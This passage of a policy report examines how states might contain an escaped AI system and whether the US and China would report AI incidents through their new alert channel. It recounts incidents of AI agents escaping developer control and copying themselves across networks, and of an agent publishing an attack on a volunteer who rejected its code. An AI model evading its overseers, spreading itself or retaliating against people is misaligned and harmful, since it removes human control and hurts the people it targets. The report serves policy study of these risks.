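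The last method is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete the system. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but it is speculative, and the programs sent to delete the system might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that planning with other countries before a crisis would open up better options, such as coordinated local shutdowns. The paper deliberately leaves out milder measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. Those would be the obvious choice for a smaller outbreak, but they require the host country's consent when the data centre is abroad. The paper therefore gives even the most powerful state little reason to believe it could contain a widespread system in secret.

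### Eight criteria for involving other states

A government could be less tempted to wait if it decided in advance what would make it ask for help. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, used as a series of questions, for deciding when to "escalate" an incident, which means bringing in other countries to help handle it.

| Question | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, no international response |
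| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | The framework proposes no exclusions |
| 3. Has someone received expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have a dangerous model's weights leaked, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, judge them together |
| 5. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
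| 6. Does the incident's spread across borders require international action? | If so, escalate |
| 7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Has a near miss exposed a danger that other AI systems may share? | If so, alert other countries |

The sixth question, the most relevant to containment, asks whether harm is still spreading, whether it can cross borders and whether containing it requires action in another country. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that the third condition can apply before any harm occurs, because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole course of such an incident.

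The researchers tried their framework on ten documented cases. Five called for escalation: a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude for espionage, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two overlapping Russian propaganda operations. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents called for an alert, as did an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The other three cases called for no international response. One was Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets, which the researchers set aside as out of scope even though their framework proposes no exclusions.

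None of the ten cases, as they happened, met the third criterion. Even the case of the agent that attacked the volunteer did not, because the agent's developer could still have intervened. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the criteria would apply to a system that spreads.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after the test, would have been a better trial. The third criterion would probably have required escalation from the moment the agents escaped, because OpenAI could hardly have confirmed that it could stop agents it did not know were loose. But nobody could have applied the criterion until OpenAI noticed the escape. The sixth criterion, taken literally, requires escalation of any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, however minor, and a government flooded with such notices might overlook the one about a spreading system.

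### Help that comes late, or at a price

Foreign help may arrive too late. If the agent in the Medicare portal had been doubling every three days with nobody removing copies, the number of copies would have grown by about 40% in the 36 hours that OpenAI's warning went unread, and by a factor of about 800 in the 29 days OpenAI took to send it. The risk that help will come late is therefore a reason to ask for it sooner, unless the system has already spread everywhere, in which case it is a reason to give up on disclosure.

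A rival may also refuse to help, or exploit the crisis. Players in RAND's game asked for ways to deter other states from attacking while the United States was distracted, and a government may fear that a rival will intervene by force. But most of the help consists of other states cleaning up their own networks. They have good reason to do this even if they dislike the country that warns them, unless they suspect the warning is a trick.

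The most serious risk is that a foreign government may keep the model. When its police seize a server running a copy, they may also get the model's weights. RAND's players wanted to capture and analyse copies of the rogue system, so a government should expect others to want the same. A state that keeps a copy running to study it could also let the outbreak start again.

This danger is greatest for a government whose escaped system is a secret frontier model, because a rival would learn from the request for help where to look for the weights. But the rival may find the copies anyway, since they are already on machines in its territory. Silence protects the weights only if the government can remove those copies before anyone notices them, and it would need foreign help to do that. If the escaped system runs on an open-weight model, a rival can already download the weights, so protecting them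 is little reason to stay silent.

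## Can a government tell only some states, and would the US–China alert channel be used?

A government that fears publicity but needs help could confide in its allies, warn its rival in private, share technical details without saying where they came from, or speak through an intermediary. Governments have done all of these with other secrets. The US–China alert channel is the obvious route for either country to tell the other about an AI incident. By early December 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would count as an incident.

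### Choosing who hears what

Intelligence services usually share secrets with allies on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without permission. This works only if every recipient complies. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people in Manchester in May 2017, American officials leaked British evidence to the press within two days. British police briefly stopped sharing information about the case with the United States. That month President Trump also told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence that reportedly came from Israel.

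A leak becomes more likely as more governments are told. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others. If the United States told only Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, its closest intelligence partners, the chance of a leak would be about 19%. If it told all 31 of its NATO allies, the chance would be about 80%.

Telling only allies also doesn't help a rival whose networks are under attack. A government can warn the rival privately, but the rival may not believe it. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that Islamist militants were planning an attack in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. The case shows that Washington will sometimes warn a rival without revealing how it knows. But the attackers were enemies of both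 countries, and the United States had no wrongdoing of its own to admit. The closest AI equivalent would be a warning about a criminal gang that had stolen a model's weights.

A government can also share a technical fact and hide where it came from. After thieves stole hacking tools from the NSA, the agency reportedly told Microsoft in early 2017 about a Windows flaw that one of the tools used. Microsoft released a patch in March without saying who had reported the flaw. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May hackers used it to spread the WannaCry worm to about 150 countries. The patch protected anyone who had installed it, including users in Russia and China, but many had not installed it and did not know that thieves already had a working attack. The same method could hide which AI agent had found a flaw. It would work less well for sharing the addresses of an escaped agent,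 because a rival that received those directly would suspect the sender.

An intermediary may be more believable than the sender. Switzerland has carried messages between the United States and Iran for decades, including in January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. For an AI incident, the intermediary would also need the expertise to judge which details a recipient needs and which would only reveal the sender's abilities.

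### Why confidentiality helps, and what it cannot do

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examine this problem in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government or company often has information that would help others cooperate, but revealing it would let adversaries or competitors adapt. For example, a state that learns it is under surveillance might change its codes. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease this "disclosure dilemma" if it can receive sensitive information, act on it and keep it from spreading. They test the argument on nuclear proliferation, war crimes, and trade and foreign investment disputes.

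The nuclear evidence concerns the IAEA, which missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards the agency became more willing to accept intelligence from its members and better at protecting it. Carnegie and Carson found that states then shared more intelligence with it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In February 1993, for instance, the agency's board looked at American satellite photographs of two undeclared sites in North Korea. Confidentiality made this evidence available, but North Korea still did not comply, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

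In the nuclear cases, states were mostly reporting somebody else's misconduct, while a government with an AI accident would be reporting its own. The trade cases are closer because companies disclose their own costs and sales figures, but they disclose them to an organisation that does not compete with them. A government using a direct US–China channel would be giving the information to its rival.

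If Beijing promised to keep quiet about an American accident, that could keep it out of the newspapers and protect national prestige and the company's share price, but Chinese intelligence would still have the details. Confidentiality between rivals therefore helps with the fear of embarrassment more than with the fear of revealing capabilities or inviting sabotage. An intermediary that removed the revealing details could do more, though both sides would have to trust it. China has a reason to be wary of such arrangements, because American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

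Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that confidentiality gives influence to the states that supply secret information, because outsiders cannot check it. A government that reported its own accident to an intermediary could use that influence to play down the danger.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive". But the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force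 the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue it and found the team not "particularly interested".

That changed in the spring of 2026, when officials, alarmed by Mythos, quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. After the May summit, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue. According to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Bessent said that talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would start within four to eight weeks. This aim was narrower than reporting accidents and required neither government to admit anything.

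Bessent made the broader proposal when he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Each side would tell the other about AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks on the alert system left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving out chips was probably wise, since Elmgren and Koh note that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms.

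The formal announcements came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), it announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) on 26 September. In this version, the next exchange "will occur in November 2026" and the two sides agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

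The texts are almost identical, except that the Chinese text calls the technology AI, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident, and the Chinese text contains no promise to report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

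Officials then described the agreement in different ways. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing on the visit, reported in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), emphasised preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Misuse is the easier subject for both governments, because somebody else is usually to blame. The Xinhua report mentions dialogue but not the incident channel.

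On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, which suggests it was not yet working. A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

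Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention the alert channel in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

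It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed that it had happened. The two sides may have met quietly, or treated the presidents' conversation as enough.

The month was also bad for trust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

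### A voluntary channel without blame

The most detailed public design for such a channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In provisional recommendations published after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel for factual, technical information about incidents. It would exclude attribution, intelligence and wider arguments about AI policy.

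The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. In each pair, diplomats would handle the relationship and specialists would judge what a message meant. The channel would have separate levels for sharing routine information, reporting incidents, and responding to them.

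Each feature of the design weakens some motives for silence but leaves others in place. The matching of features to motives below is inferred from the proposal, which doesn't state it.

| Feature | Motive it weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, with no enforceable commitments | Fear that a report will lead to compulsory inspections or a pause | A government can stay silent without breaking a promise |
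| Facts only, without attribution | Fear of exposing sources and methods, or of confessing fault | The facts may reveal a capability, and the recipient can guess whose system it was |
| Civilian agencies at both ends | Fear that the rival's armed forces will treat the report as a threat | Those forces may still read the report and look for weaknesses to exploit |
| Shared dangers only | Fear of helping a rival and getting nothing in return | Thefts by either state stay outside the channel |
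| Two members | Fear of leaks that would damage prestige or a leading company | The rival itself can leak, and allies have to hear some other way |
| Regular use between emergencies | Fear that any message will cause alarm | Many small reports may together reveal a good deal |

The listed principles don't include confidentiality, which Carnegie and Carson consider the most important feature. A rule against publishing the other side's notices would be easy to add, though hard to enforce in Washington once officials had briefed Congress.

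The design also covers some kinds of incident much better than others. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An agent attacking hospitals in several countries would qualify. The theft of model weights by a criminal group might also qualify, since the proposal includes theft by third parties. But if China stole an American model, the United States would have to raise the matter elsewhere. A laboratory that found a dangerous ability in a routine test would probably have nothing to report, because no emergency had begun.

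Sarah Godek and Elmgren later developed a more ambitious version in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which recommends a standing body modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. The body would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could help both sides learn from accidents, but they would also create pressure to say who was at fault. A government willing to send a bare warning might be reluctant to attend a meeting where its rival's engineers asked how the accident had happened.

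Both versions depend on domestic reporting systems, which Elmgren and Koh concede are underdeveloped in both countries. They argue that the governments should not wait for better systems, because building a channel also takes time.

### Would anyone answer?

The existing US–China hotlines have a poor record. The two governments have a line between their leaders and, since 2008, a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Calls on the military link require 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh list four occasions when the lines did not help.

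| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | China left the defence line dormant and cancelled other military talks |
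| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crossed the United States, which shot it down | China left the defence line dormant |

In 1999 and 2023 American officials wanted to talk at once, and China declined. President Clinton did not reach Jiang Zemin until a week after the embassy bombing. In 2023 China's defence ministry refused a call with the US defence secretary, saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. These refusals were a way to show anger, so a faster line would not have prevented them.

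China did take a call in the autumn of 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack before the presidential election. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that none was coming. This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI notice meant to prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not outweigh the four failures in open crises. Beijing was already worried and wanted the information, there had been no public humiliation to protest against, and Milley had no accident to admit.

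However, the failures are weaker evidence against the alert channel than they seem. They show that China may refuse to listen when it is angry, but not whether either government would report an incident involving its own AI system, because none of the calls depended on a state revealing an accident that the other did not know about. If an American AI agent had secretly entered Chinese networks, Beijing would have no grievance to express by ignoring the first message, and it would have a strong interest in reading it.

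A written notice is also harder to refuse than a telephone call. The United States and Russia have exchanged written messages about nuclear weapons through permanently staffed centres since 1988, including more than 25,000 under the New START treaty between 2011 and early 2023. When Russia suspended the treaty, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. Routine notices can therefore continue even when relations are very bad. But these notices mostly concerned planned movements, inspections and tests, and disclosing those embarrassed neither government.

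A closer comparison may be the arrangement for cyber incidents that Washington and Moscow added to those centres in 2013. Its first reported use was in October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The administration had set it up to reduce misunderstandings, but used it to make an accusation. The United States and China could easily use their alert channel the same way, because a government needs much less courage to ask about a suspicious agent in its networks than to announce that one of its own agents has escaped.

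Outside specialists are hopeful about talks but cautious about what they will achieve. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) gives the American view that practice matters before an emergency. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told ThePrint that outcomes would probably be limited, but that a way to share observations of incidents would be an important start. Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust.

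Some Chinese experts make a similar case. Xiao argues that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while competing, and finds it remarkable that their governments went more than two years without official AI talks. According to a text from Xiao's institution, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, either side could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. In Singapore, whose security and trade depend on both powers, Lim and Kok see the proposal as recognition that the risks are urgent. They consider cybersecurity a promising area for cooperation but list mistrust and competition as obstacles.

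If the channel opens, its first messages will probably concern criminals, stolen models held by third parties, or software flaws that threaten both countries. Such messages carry little risk for the sender. Through them, officials on each side could also learn who answers, how quickly, and whether the other side keeps information confidential. A government would want to know this before reporting an accident of its own.
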